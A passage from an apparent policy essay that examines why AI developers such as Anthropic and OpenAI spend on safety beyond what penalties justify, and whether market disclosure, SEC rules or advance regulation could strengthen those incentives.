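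### Why developers spend more than the penalties justify

If ordinary penalties are as weak as those for data breaches, the model suggests a developer would spend nothing on expensive safety work. Developers do spend something, so they must have other reasons or fear something worse than an ordinary penalty.

**Founders' beliefs** are the simplest explanation for Anthropic's voluntary safety spending. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that will probably assume a high p₀ for his own company, and may care about harm that the company would never have to pay for. If he counts all of that harm, penalties hardly affect how much he chooses to spend.

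Anthropic's founders also have the power to act on their beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason.

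But beliefs have not always outweighed competition. An article on the AI Now Institute's website reports that Anthropic amended a core safety principle as competition grew. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also says the company's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, which many safety researchers consider especially dangerous. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and a coalition that the Center for AI Safety organised declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

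**Recruitment** gives even a developer without such founders a reason to spend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, because it supports his case for building frontier models. Skilled researchers are scarce, so losing them hurts a developer, and this can happen before any failure. Employees also know much more than customers or investors about what happens inside a developer, but many own shares and lose money if a delay lowers the company's value.

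Business customers create incentives both for and against safety spending. They want agents that obey instructions, and *AI Governance through Markets*, by Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), argues that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major obstacle to selling it to businesses. But the users who threatened to leave OpenAI in September did so over a delay, which suggests that customers may want a safe model but refuse to wait for one.

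**Fear of the government** fits OpenAI's decision well. In June, during a standoff between Anthropic and the US administration, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a government order would cost it billions in revenue. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that California's attorney general announced his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The timing doesn't prove a link, since the company had also learned a lot from the break-in, which could explain the decision. If the government was the reason, safety spending does depend on expected penalties, but the penalties that matter are legal penalties and orders to stop selling rather than market penalties.

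**Publicity** is a weaker explanation for either decision. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's decision before the company confirmed it, and Anthropic's delay was already in a legal document. Jackson adds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Still, calling a model too dangerous to release does make it sound powerful, and Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, accuses Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Publicity may better explain why Amodei announced the delay in a 4,000-word essay than the delay itself.

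These motives are hard to separate because they usually lead a developer to do the same things. Internal budgets would help distinguish them. For example, a developer that mostly fears losing customers would probably spend little on preventing its models from helping people make dangerous viruses, while one whose founders fear a catastrophe would probably spend heavily on this even if nobody outside the company could see it.

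### Could markets reward care better?

Tomei and colleagues think that investors, insurers and customers could give developers much stronger incentives if they knew more. Insurers could charge careless companies more, auditors could check companies' claims, large customers could put safety conditions in contracts, and investors could examine the risks before providing money. All four groups need information they can compare, so Tomei and colleagues call for standardised disclosures about AI. They don't claim that markets alone would be enough.

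The paper values an AI investment at

E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much investors dislike risk. Take two developers that each expect to earn $10bn. The careful one has a σ of $10bn and the careless one a σ of $30bn. If investors can't tell them apart and assume $20bn for both, then with a λ of 0.2 they value each at $6bn. If disclosure lets them see the difference, they value the careful developer at $8bn and the careless one at $4bn. The careful developer has gained $2bn without anything going wrong.

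That reward shrinks when investors are optimistic. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low during hype, and with a λ of 0.05 the careful developer would gain only $500m. A more serious limitation is that E(X) includes only the investor's returns, unless someone deliberately adds the harm to others. If a developer's carelessness hurts only strangers who can't make the developer pay, the formula gives both developers the same value, however much they disclose.

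Large customers could set conditions that protect other people too. A government that buys AI, for instance, could require its suppliers to test for dangerous capabilities before any failure occurs. But a powerful buyer can also punish restraint. Nolan reports that in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

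*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes legal changes that could supply the missing information. Listed companies would report AI incidents promptly and describe in every annual report their AI risks and how they manage them. The SEC would prosecute false claims about AI. Congress would reverse a 2012 law that raised the number of shareholders a company could have before it must report publicly, from 500 to 2,000 in most cases. That change would matter for OpenAI, which is still private.

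The history of breach disclosure supports only modest hopes for disclosure rules. Notification laws seem to have reduced identity theft a little, but companies have reported few incidents to investors, and their general warnings became less informative after the SEC's 2011 guidance. Standard wording can satisfy a duty to give general warnings more easily than a duty to report particular events to particular people. Strauss and colleagues are more optimistic about the SEC's cybersecurity rule, which they think "seems to have worked" because companies now report incidents faster and appear to devote more resources to security.

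The choice between the two kinds of disclosure is especially important for harm to third parties. A developer worth $1.3tn that does $1bn of harm to strangers could reasonably decide that investors don't need to know, because the harm is less than 0.1% of its value. An AI law modelled on breach notification would require the developer to tell the people it had harmed, however little the incident cost the company. The law would still miss failures that nobody had detected. Developers may report more if they don't expect a penalty for reporting, as Takshashila suggests.

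### The case for rules before a failure

Others think better information would not solve the main problem. Jackson calls it negligent to rely on any private company to decide whether its own model is safe enough to release. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but points out that Google, SpaceX's AI business and Meta had strong reasons to hurry because they were behind. Karpf (2026) likewise argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a few companies competing for customers and investment will produce the worst outcomes. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules set in advance because insurers have failed to judge how careful their clients are.

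The spending formula and the race model both partly support this view. A penalty's power to deter is limited by how much the developer has to lose, but a safety requirement doesn't depend on the developer's wealth. A rule that slows all developers equally also lets the leader take more care without losing its lead.

Amodei agrees that voluntary action isn't enough. He wants a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Karpf supports regulation but doubts that Amodei should decide how it works, partly because Anthropic is winning the AI race. A company in the lead has a commercial reason to favour rules that slow everyone down.

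Regulators would also need to know which precautions work. The right amount of safety spending in the formula depends on k and p₀, and a regulator can misjudge these just as a developer can. If a regulator requires expensive tests that barely reduce the risk, it wastes money and may draw staff away from better work. Inspectors with access to developers' internal records could improve the estimates before a disaster provides the evidence.

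A national law also can't slow foreign rivals. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead, unless Chinese developers waited too.
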